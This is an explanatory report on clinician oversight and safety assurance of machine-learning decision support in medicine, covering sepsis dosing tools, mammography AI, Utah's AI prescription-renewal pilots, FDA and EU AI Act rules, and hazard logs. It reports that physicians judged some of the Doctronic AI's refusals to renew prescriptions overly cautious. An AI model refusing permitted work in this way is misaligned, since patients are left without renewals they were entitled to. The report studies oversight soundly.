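# Safety Assurance and Clinician Oversight of Machine-Learning Decision Support in Medicine

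## Why opaque models weaken human control over clinical decisions

Clinical decision support, which hospitals have used for decades, is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis or treatment. The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s ran on "if-then" rules drawn from human expertise, and rule-based software still handles many routine tasks, such as guiding doctors towards safe prescriptions. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) point out in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that this software behaves predictably. In machine learning, developers instead feed an algorithm large numbers of past cases, and the algorithm fits a mathematical model that links the inputs to the outcomes. People do not write the model's rules and often cannot work them out afterwards.

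*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a range of decision-support tools, including some that present information, some that calculate a risk score and some that recommend a treatment. A risk score estimates the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition, such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The sepsis screening tools listed in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2021) include one that combines six variables by logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and another that runs 86 variables through a neural network. Image readers classify scans. Vara MG, a German product for breast screening, tags mammograms it rates as highly unsuspicious and alerts a radiologist who has passed as normal one it rates as highly suspicious.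 The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Language-model advisers work through conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system in which the model interviews the patient, and a primary care physician then reviews the case, edits it and authorises any advice before the patient receives it.

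Many of these models are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot follow how they get from input to output. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives three possible reasons: the company may keep the algorithm secret, the users may lack technical training, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. Regulation can help with secrecy and education with the lack of training, but neither removes the complexity. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them, which can number in the millions. Developers can print out all of these strengths but, as Stier (2026) explains in *Lost in digitalization*, they still struggle to trace how the network selected, weighted and combined features to reach a given output. Not every learned model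 has this problem. Anyone with the weights of the six-variable sepsis score, for example, could work out a patient's result by hand.

Two groups help prevent such a model from harming patients. Clinicians provide oversight, which means they check the outputs and have the power to reject, change or stop them. Safety engineers look for hazards, which are situations that could lead to patient harm, such as untreated low blood pressure. Their wider task is safety assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers commonly present the argument and evidence for this in a written safety case, which covers that use in a stated setting.

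### Control and knowledge

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that opaque models weaken the position of both clinicians and safety engineers, for the same reasons. They start from the question of when a person is morally responsible for an action. Many philosophers set two conditions, which go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person had control over the decision or action, or lost it only through recklessness. The knowledge condition, which the paper calls "epistemic", requires that the person understood the action and its likely consequences well enough, or failed to only through negligence. Someone who doesn't meet both conditions has an excuse. In more practical terms, according to Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the person could practically have chosen not to cause the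 outcome and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Legal liability follows separate rules.

A doctor who uses the AI Clinician still decides whether to give the fluid, and Habli and colleagues accept that the doctor meets both conditions, control and knowledge, for this final choice. They worry about the earlier step of interpreting the patient's data, which the software now does. The doctor has less control over this step because they cannot redirect the calculation once it is under way, and cannot be sure that it serves their clinical aims, since the designers could not write all of those aims into the model. The doctor also has less knowledge because they cannot tell how the measurements produced the dose. Workload and a growing habit of relying on the software then put pressure on the doctor's final choice as well.

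They give two bedside examples. In the first, patients lose water through the skin and breath, which no electronic record captures, so the software may suggest more fluid for a patient when any clinician in the room can see that the patient already has too much. This example is slightly odd, since unrecorded losses would make a chart overstate the fluid in the body, but the point holds for anything that is visible at the bedside and missing from the record. In the second, a clinician might ignore a wildly abnormal blood result, suspecting an error in sampling, processing or transcription, while the software may treat it as accurate.

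In both cases the doctor can correct the error without seeing inside the model, just by knowing what information it lacked or used without checking. Harder cases arise when doctor and model have the same data but reach different, defensible answers. Lawton and colleagues expect most disagreements to be like this, because AI outputs are seldom obviously wrong. They ran simulated consultations in diabetes and obstetrics, with practising clinicians, actors as patients and a mock-up of an AI tool. One obstetric participant objected that the recommendation ignored the patient's trauma from an earlier delivery. As with the waterlogged patient, the clinician could identify what had been left out. A participant in the diabetes group simply disagreed with the output, felt "a bit bewildered", and lost confidence in the consultation. Because the AI was simulated, the study shows how clinicians reacted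 but does not measure how often real models err.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) takes a more relaxed view, in which responsibility can be shared as it is for any other complex technology. The designer answers for design and performance, the physician and the institution for use, and the physician for acting on the output, perhaps even when the AI behaved in a way that nobody anticipated. Habli and colleagues also hold the doctor to the final choice, but the two papers disagree about whether that choice is enough to make the doctor responsible when the doctor had no good way to judge the advice. Under Porter and colleagues' wording, a doctor who could practically have refused the dose passes the control test. Knowledge is harder to establish, because foreseeing harm from a particular dose takes some grasp of why it might be wrong. Porter and colleagues add that the answers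 will often be matters of degree, which seems right because opacity can reduce a doctor's responsibility without eliminating it.

Physicians seem willing to accept accountability for decisions made with AI. Participants in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* held that they remain accountable even when they do not fully control how the AI works. Professional guidance also holds clinicians accountable, but *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* calls this principle ethically strained where clinicians cannot realistically scrutinize the output.

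### The safety engineer's position

With older medical software, such as that in infusion pumps and pacemakers, engineers could write down what the device had to do and then check that it did so. Good sepsis treatment is hard to specify this way. Clinicians treat sepsis differently, doctors set the general plan while nurses make minute-by-minute changes, and best practice changes too, lately away from fluids and towards vasopressors. Any specification for a tool like the AI Clinician has to rest on a limited set of vital signs and laboratory results, so it covers only part of what clinicians mean by good treatment. Machine learning lets developers build such tools anyway, because a model can be trained towards a goal without explicit instructions for reaching it. Porter and colleagues call such systems "under-specified".

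If nobody can fully state what the software is intended to do, engineers cannot work through all the clinical situations in which it might fail, so their estimate of the risk to patients stays uncertain. Technical test results alone do not remove this uncertainty. Habli and colleagues complain that developers often stop at testing robustness, such as whether a model still performs on data it was not trained on, and never trace how the remaining errors would affect patients.

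The control problem is how to reduce the risk. In a rule-based system, an engineer can rewrite a dangerous rule. Challen and colleagues note that after a drug safety alert, a programmer can update the rules by hand, but a learned model must be retrained on data that do not yet exist for the new practice. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for the system's decisions. They want accountability assessments that include developers and safety engineers, safety cases that developers revise once the tool is in use, and some consensus before deployment on how much loss of control and knowledge is acceptable.

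### The dilemma, and whether partial checking escapes it

Limiting a tool to advice, the usual reassurance, still leaves clinicians with a dilemma, according to Habli and colleagues. Clinicians can take the time to form their own opinion of the best treatment, in which case the tool adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly, which further weakens their control and knowledge. Engineers therefore have to assure the safety of a system that includes the clinician, and they cannot do this by testing the software alone.

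There is some evidence that having to verify a model's output can cancel out the time it saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft reports on how well patients with chronic illnesses were keeping to their treatment. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts on a page that set each passage beside the relevant chart. They scored the drafts at 4.86 out of 10, where 5 stood for their usual handwritten standard, changed about 8% of the content and found no safety-critical errors. They scored the time saved at 4.79, again no better than usual, which the researchers attributed to the physicians' sense that they had to verify everything. The pilot was tiny and used ratings rather than timings, but the explanation is plausible because a doctor who answers for every sentence has to read a good draft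 as closely as a bad one.

The dilemma leaves out benefits other than saving time, such as prompting a clinician to reconsider a case. In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist using the Vara MG software reads the images first. An alert appears only if the radiologist has judged them clear and the model rates them highly suspicious, and the radiologist then decides again. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with this software. Alerts appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 and rejected the rest, so they do not appear to have accepted alerts blindly. Of the women with accepted alerts, 204 had breast cancer. They made up about an eighth of all the cancers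 found in the group, although the other reader might have caught some of them anyway. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Their first reading was also not wholly independent of the model, because the worklist already showed which examinations it had tagged as normal.

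*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial of whether radiologists can check some cases less. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a scheme in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. The model also marked suspicious areas. Interval cancers, those found after a clear result but before the next screening, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity, here the share of women with breast cancer whose cancer the screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and false alarms did not increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

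This does escape the dilemma, but it depends on some favourable conditions. Mammogram readers answer one narrow question. Two years of follow-up reveal many of the cancers they missed, so a very large trial could show that lighter checking did no measurable harm. At least one radiologist still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues modelled the further step of dropping human reading for the 57% of examinations that their software tagged as normal. Detection stayed well above the level without AI, but the modelled scheme would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists using the software had found among those examinations.

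The radiologist still does not know why an image received a low score. Trust in the score rests on the trial, and whoever set the threshold decided that low-scored images would get less human attention. Control over the individual case has therefore partly passed from the radiologist to the people who set the policy. Evidence to support such a policy is harder to get for fluid doses in sepsis, because follow-up rarely shows which dose was wrong. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the AI Clinician's developers had tested it only on past records.

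Everyday use may fall somewhere between the two halves of the dilemma. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians working with AI information on sepsis, found that when clinicians agreed with the AI, it had most often matched a plan they already had. They less often adopted the AI's plan without having formed their own. One participant, who was inclined not to give fluids and saw that most clinicians had made the same choice, felt "a little reassurance". Such confirmation keeps the clinician thinking, but it raises confidence whether or not the plan is right. It is also little guide to what happens when the clinician and the AI disagree. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* suggests that once clinicians regard an AI as an expert guide, they will find it hard to justify ignoring its output.

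### Drugs, colleagues and blood tests

Another objection is that opacity in models is acceptable because much of medicine is opaque too. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without knowing exactly how it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* adds that, on some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. It concludes that opaque tools are defensible with a human in the loop, but not when they act alone. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* makes the same point about paracetamol, magnetic resonance imaging and the judgement of colleagues, since an intensivist's decision to admit a patient often rests partly on intuition. Demanding more of software therefore looks like a double standard. Medical history gives the objection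 some weight. Tested results proved more reliable than explanation in the case of radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred because of a theory of how breast cancer recurs that clinical trials later showed to be false.

Stier replies that a drug's mechanism stays constant, whereas an adaptive model keeps changing after approval, and even a locked one may start to draw on new kinds of data. This is a good argument against adaptive models but a much weaker one against a locked model with fixed inputs. A stronger reply is that an opaque treatment recommender leaves the doctor unable to explain why this patient should have this treatment. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot say how it acts on the brain, but has made the diagnosis and judged that the patient should have the drug. Trials of lithium also test one substance for a stated purpose, while a recommender may recommend a different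 dose for each patient, so a good average result can hide bad advice for some of them.

Doctors who disagree can discuss their reasoning, even though nobody can inspect a consultant's neurons and the reasons people give for a decision are sometimes rationalisations. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* notes that doctors' training prepares them to explain their reasoning to each other, and that in doing so they may detect each other's errors and blind spots. Even a poor explanation can reveal that one of them never noticed the patient's swollen legs. A bare risk score allows no such exchange. A language-model adviser does to some extent, since the clinician can mention the swelling and ask whether it changes the advice, but the answer may not report how the model reached its first conclusion. Lawton and colleagues warn against treating an AI tool as a senior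 colleague to whom the clinician should defer.

The closest comparison is probably the laboratory test, which, like most decision support, supplies information for someone else to act on. Few clinicians could describe the chemistry inside the analyser, but they can still set aside an anomalous blood result because they know how samples go wrong and what a spoiled one looks like. They have no comparable experience with a new model's mistakes, so someone has to find those mistakes by testing and then teach clinicians to recognise them.

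## Setting what the model may do and what the clinician must be able to check

Testers need to know what a model is for before they can check it for mistakes, so an assurance project begins with a statement of intended use. This specifies which patients the tool serves, who will use it, where, and for what decision. For the AI Clinician, it might cover adults with sepsis in intensive care, whose intensivist receives suggested doses of fluid and vasopressors. Each part of the statement limits the conclusions that test results can support. The system learned from intensive-care records, so good results in intensive care would be weak evidence for using it on a general ward, where staff take fewer measurements and may have no specialist available to question a dose.

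The statement must also specify how much authority the software has. People use "decision support" for anything from software that displays a number to software that changes a pump's setting, and a clinician needs different information and powers to check each, even when the underlying model is the same.

### Five levels of authority

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale. Software at A0 only supplies information, at A1 it gives advice, at A2 it acts once a person confirms, at A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it manages care and adapts its own approach. Each level applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, so a single product can sit at several levels at once. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises it for the particular patient.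 Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the software acts and whether its scope can change.

The table applies the scale to a sepsis tool like the AI Clinician. The setups from A2 upwards are hypothetical, and the last column is one interpretation of what oversight would require at each level.

| Level | What the tool does | What the doctor must be able to check |
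|---|---|---|
| A0 | Charts blood pressure, blood tests and fluid given so far | Whether the data are correct and complete |
| A1 | Suggests a vasopressor dose, and the doctor writes any order | Which data the tool used, what it lacked and how well it performs on such patients |
| A2 | Fills in the order, which takes effect only when the doctor signs it | All of the above, plus the drug, dose and rate in the draft |
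| A3 | Changes the pump rate within preset limits without asking | Whether the limits suit this patient, what the tool has done and how to take over |
| A4 | Manages the treatment over hours or days and adapts its own plan | Whether the changing plan still serves the patient's goals |

Liu and Liu treat two of the steps between levels as critical. The first is from A1 to A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that can take effect, and they require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. At A1, a doctor who likes a suggestion still has to write the order, which gives them another chance to notice that the patient already has too much fluid. At A2, the software has already drafted the order, and the doctor can release it with one click. Signing twenty drafts in a batch would not count as authorising each case, and a doctor who cannot see which data the model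 used is hardly informed.

At the second step, from A2 to A3, the software may act without anyone approving that action for that patient at the time. The doctor may have agreed to the arrangement beforehand and may even be watching the monitor, but can only correct what the software has already done. A nurse can turn down a vasopressor pump within seconds, but correction comes too late for some treatments, such as a litre of fluid, which is hard to remove once given.

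A higher level of autonomy does not always mean a higher risk. An A3 tool that automatically orders a repeat blood test could do less harm than an A1 tool whose bad dosing advice doctors usually follow. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* by comparing a machine that mows a lawn badly with a car that drifts out of its lane.

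Festor and colleagues, some of whom developed the AI Clinician, proposed an earlier five-level scale, whose numbers do not match the newer ones. At their level 2, the AI changes the doses while doctors continually check. At level 3, doctors no longer check continually, and the AI must detect when its uncertainty is high and alert them. Liu and Liu would probably class both as A3, because no one approves each change. The older scale is useful because it separates constant supervision from occasional backup, which matters a great deal to a nurse with several patients. Its example of level 3 is a ventilator that adjusts itself to wean a patient off breathing support, so some delegation in intensive care is already familiar. Festor and colleagues thought that level 4, with no human backup, was unrealistic for drug dosing and might never be desirable.

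Liu and Liu propose that hospitals write down each tool's permissions and operating conditions, much as they define what a member of staff may do. Under their proposal, a hospital would withhold the action, suspend it or move the tool down a level if those conditions were not met, and a tool could stay at A1 or A2 permanently. Their worked cases show how to classify a tool, but not that any tool is safe at its level. They say independent researchers still need to find out whether different assessors would classify the same tool the same way.

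Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* for letting software act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest, which they expect to work better overall. The modelled scheme in German breast screening would delegate in this way, with nobody reading the examinations that the software tagged as normal. The American Medical Association accepts the possibility of delegation, but its framework for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks itself, holds that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reports in *AMA* (2026).

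### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to gather such evidence in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive regulatory requirements for companies that want to test AI. American law does not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah granted a waiver and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled it did not plan to intervene. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to process prescription renewals. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, and leaves injured patients free to sue the company.

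The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must confirm the medicine, ask about side effects and allergies, check for drug interactions and establish that the treatment still works. Complex or contradictory cases go to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases of review. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three, clinicians check a random sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, phase one is A2 and delegation begins in phase two.

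Published accounts disagree about the size of phase one and the extent of review in phase two. Healthesystems reports that phase one covers the first 250 patients and that physicians then review every decision for the next 1,000. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the first figure as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The disagreement about phase two matters for safety because a reviewer who checks one case in ten will not see most isolated errors.

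Fierce Healthcare's figures come from phase one of the pilot, which was still under way after seven months and in which a physician reviewed every decision the AI made. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the remaining 9%, a second physician thought the first one's request for more information was unnecessary. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and considered the other refusals overly cautious.

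These numbers are more encouraging for a tool that drafts decisions than for one that makes them. The first reviewer held back about one in eleven recommended renewals, and in phase two those prescriptions would already have gone out. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. They judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask about a symptom. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more medications. This might remove needless refusals, but the company would then have to measure agreement again, because the old rates were measured before the change.

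A second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before release, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Neither of Doctronic's figures for recommended renewals would meet the 98% requirement, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

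Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They objected to the AI authorising refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, saying that a physician still reviewed every refill. That answers the objection for phase one but not for the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

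About three months into the experiment, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. It also noted that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, and that the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic argues that the hassle of renewing prescriptions leads patients to stop taking their medicine. The experiment has nevertheless grown, and by October Utah had pilots with four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

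### What American law asks of the developer

For software that only advises, the main question in American law is whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January to delete a reference to time-critical decisions, a change it called a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers where the agency intends to enforce the law.

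Software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets all four criteria in the statute. *2026 FDA Guidance* (Innolitics, 2026), a consultancy's transcript of the corrected text, includes dozens of examples. Under the first criterion, the software must not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor. An image reader such as Vara MG would fail this criterion. Software may use a single blood pressure reading, but software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration is a device. The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. Under the third, the software must support a health professional's decision by offering recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement, so software that advises patients is a device.

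The FDA has loosened its approach to the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score or a single specific answer counted as a device. In 2023 an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw that guidance, arguing that it went beyond the statute. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It gives the example of a tool that names a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. A tool that estimates the risk of future heart trouble also qualifies, unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

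This reading is worrying because it lets the developer decide whether only one option is appropriate, and the FDA may never examine that decision before hospitals use the tool. A doctor shown a single antibiotic can simply accept it instead of having to choose among three. But the industry was right that padding a list with poor options so that it counts as "recommendations" would not make anyone safer.

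The fourth criterion bears most directly on opaque models. The developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they must have;
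- how the algorithm works in general terms, which data the developer used and what the validation studies found, including any groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely;
- for each patient, the relevant facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

These disclosures would help with both of the bedside errors that Habli and colleagues describe. A list of inputs would show the doctor that the model has no data on water lost through the skin, and a warning about an unexpected value might reveal a spoiled blood sample. The disclosures would help less when the doctor disagrees with the model's output but is working from the same information.

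The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead them to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. The agency reasons that urgency makes this bias worse by leaving less time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, however much the developer discloses.

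This rule divides the software used in sepsis care by how urgently clinicians must act. An alarm that warns of sepsis is a device. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and lists several suitable intravenous fluids can be exempt. The AI Clinician would probably be a device, even if it were fully transparent, because a doctor treating dangerously low blood pressure has no time to read a validation study.

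A product that fails a criterion comes under the FDA's device rules, which can require clearance or approval before sale. American law therefore relies more on the regulator's review for urgent decisions and more on the clinician's for slower ones. The weakness in relying on the clinician is that the criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but exemption does not generally depend on showing that busy clinicians read the disclosures or use them to catch errors.

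### What European law asks, and from when

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. These systems include AI used as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement in May 2026 settled a long-running question by confirming that such products must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's existing medical device rules.

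The text of the oversight duty appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, such as a hospital, to put in place. Whoever oversees the system must be able to:

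- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state, for example with a stop button.

Stopping the tool at A1 only means closing a window, but stopping it at A3 takes more thought. If a tool controls a vasopressor pump, cutting off the drug could make the patient's blood pressure collapse, so the safe state might be to hold the last rate and call a nurse. Engineers have to define the safe state before the tool goes live, which is one reason the project starts by setting the level of authority.

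None of this binds the makers of medical AI yet. The AI Act's last provisions were to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties for products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Until then the existing device rules continue to apply. The regulation justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up their assessment systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

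It also responds to concern about duplicate rules by letting the European Commission limit duties in the AI Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. According to Orrick, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the legal act that clarifies this. Since the duties start on the same day, a manufacturer could find out very late whether it must meet parts of Article 14 separately.

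### Whether an opaque model can comply

Neither text requires the clinician to be able to follow the model's calculation. The FDA accepts machine learning as a general approach that a developer may describe, and its disclosure advice applies however complex or proprietary the software is. In one FDA example, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Although the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and the decision is not urgent, the FDA still calls it a device. The developer did not adequately disclose the inputs, gave no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and did not tell clinicians the key variables behind each recommendation.

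A developer could fix the first two faults with better documentation, without changing the model, but the third is harder to fix. For the six-variable sepsis score, the software could display the patient's values and their weights. For a neural network, the developer would probably use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the model has produced its output. One example is a ranking of input features. The guidance does not settle whether a ranking would be enough, and a ranking can mislead if it does not reflect how the model reached its output. Since the FDA also allows alternative approaches, a developer could argue that an opaque model for unhurried decisions is exempt, but could not be sure that the FDA would agree.

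Article 14 looks easier to satisfy. It requires providers to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", and links correct interpretation to the tools and methods available. A hospital could argue that its doctors know how accurate the model is and where it performs badly, and that they can overrule it. The doctors would then have real control over whether to act on an output, but limited knowledge of why the model produced it.

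*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements for such oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but whether a doctor remains aware of automation bias depends on the doctor, the shift and the screen, and awareness may not be enough to resist the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the law's focus on providers inadequate because a system's design and the context of its use both contribute to the bias. For example, hospitals set doctors' workloads, which a manufacturer's warning about over-reliance cannot change.

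## Finding hazards and turning them into safety requirements

After a hospital and a developer agree on what a tool is for and how much authority it has, the assurance team looks for ways this use could harm a patient. The team starts with the care pathway, the series of steps staff take with a patient, because a wrong dose on a screen causes injury only if a doctor orders it and a nurse sets the pump to deliver it.

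### From the care pathway to a hazard log

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) does this for a model similar to the AI Clinician. Both models recommend doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis and were trained on the same American database, but this one uses a deep neural network. In the paper's pathway, which is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, a doctor decides on doses, sees the model's recommendation and then makes a final decision, which a nurse carries out.

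Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant searched the pathway for hazards. They used SHARD, a method adapted from the chemical industry, which applies five guidewords to each step: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. The team identified six hazards in the step where the nurse gives a vasopressor: the patient might get no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, the wrong dose, a delayed dose, or a dose that differs sharply from the one before. They set "early" aside because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help. A hazard list therefore depends on current medical knowledge, and someone has to revisit it when that knowledge changes.

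The team looked for causes by working backwards from each hazard through the earlier steps. They listed 19 causes for the sudden change in dose. Some arise at the bedside, such as a kinked line, a failed pump, or a syringe that holds only saline because nobody added the drug. Others arise from the doctor's decision, such as accepting a sharp change that the model recommended. Faulty data can also cause the hazard, if the model receives another patient's test results or a value in the wrong units. Only five of the 19 causes concern how the developers built the model, so a team that tested only for those would miss most of them.

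The team then considers how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sudden drop in dose can quickly send blood pressure down, and a sudden rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Jia and colleagues rated the severity "major/considerable" on a scale from a National Health Service (NHS) safety standard. Their summary of the hazard does not rate likelihood, which is hard to estimate for a new model, whereas engineers can look up how often pumps fail. The chance that a model causes this harm is roughly the product of the chances that it recommends a sudden dose change, that the doctor accepts it, that nobody at the bedside stops it, and that the patient suffers as a result. Past records can show only how often the model recommends such a change.

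The team records all this in a hazard log, with one entry for each hazard. The completed entry below draws on the analysis by Jia and colleagues, but its likelihood and status rows are an interpretation of their results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Sudden change of vasopressor dose between two consecutive doses |
| Step in the pathway | Nurse gives the vasopressor as the doctor decided |
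| Main causes | Model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it; wrong patient data; kinked line, pump failure or wrongly prepared syringe |
| Possible harm | After a sharp drop: very low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure, heart attack. After a sharp rise: high blood pressure, abnormal heart rhythm, stroke, fluid on the lungs |
| Severity | Major/considerable |
| Likelihood | Unknown for patients. The redesigned model recommends such a change for 8% of test patients |
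| Existing controls | Pump alarm; nurse refers back to the doctor if concerned |
| New controls | Recent change in dose added to the model's inputs; training penalty for large jumps |
| Safety requirement | Sudden changes in recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice" |
| Evidence | Rate of large jumps in 2,160 test patients: clinicians 3%, original model 35%, redesigned model 8% |
| Status | Open until someone sets a numerical limit and tests how often doctors accept a jump |

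It must be possible to test whether a model has failed a safety requirement. The requirement on sudden changes in vasopressor dose contains no number, so Jia and colleagues tested it by counting a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). For comparison, doctors already consider a total norepinephrine dose above 0.5 µg/kg/min high. Clinicians had made such a sudden change in 60 of the 2,160 patients, while the original model would have recommended one for 756.

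The team added the latest change in dose to the model's inputs and added a term to the training formula that penalised recommendations more than 0.75 away from the previous dose. The redesigned model recommended a sudden change for 170 patients. The team concluded that it met the requirement, although it still recommended sudden changes at nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A stricter requirement might limit such recommendations to 3% of patients in unseen records, and the redesigned model would fail it.

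The model's use of dose bands creates a further gap. It chooses among five bands, whose typical doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. A jump from no drug to the top band counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to the top band, a change of 0.746, does not, though the two are almost the same for the patient.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the rewards that follow different actions. Such software usually learns by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston.

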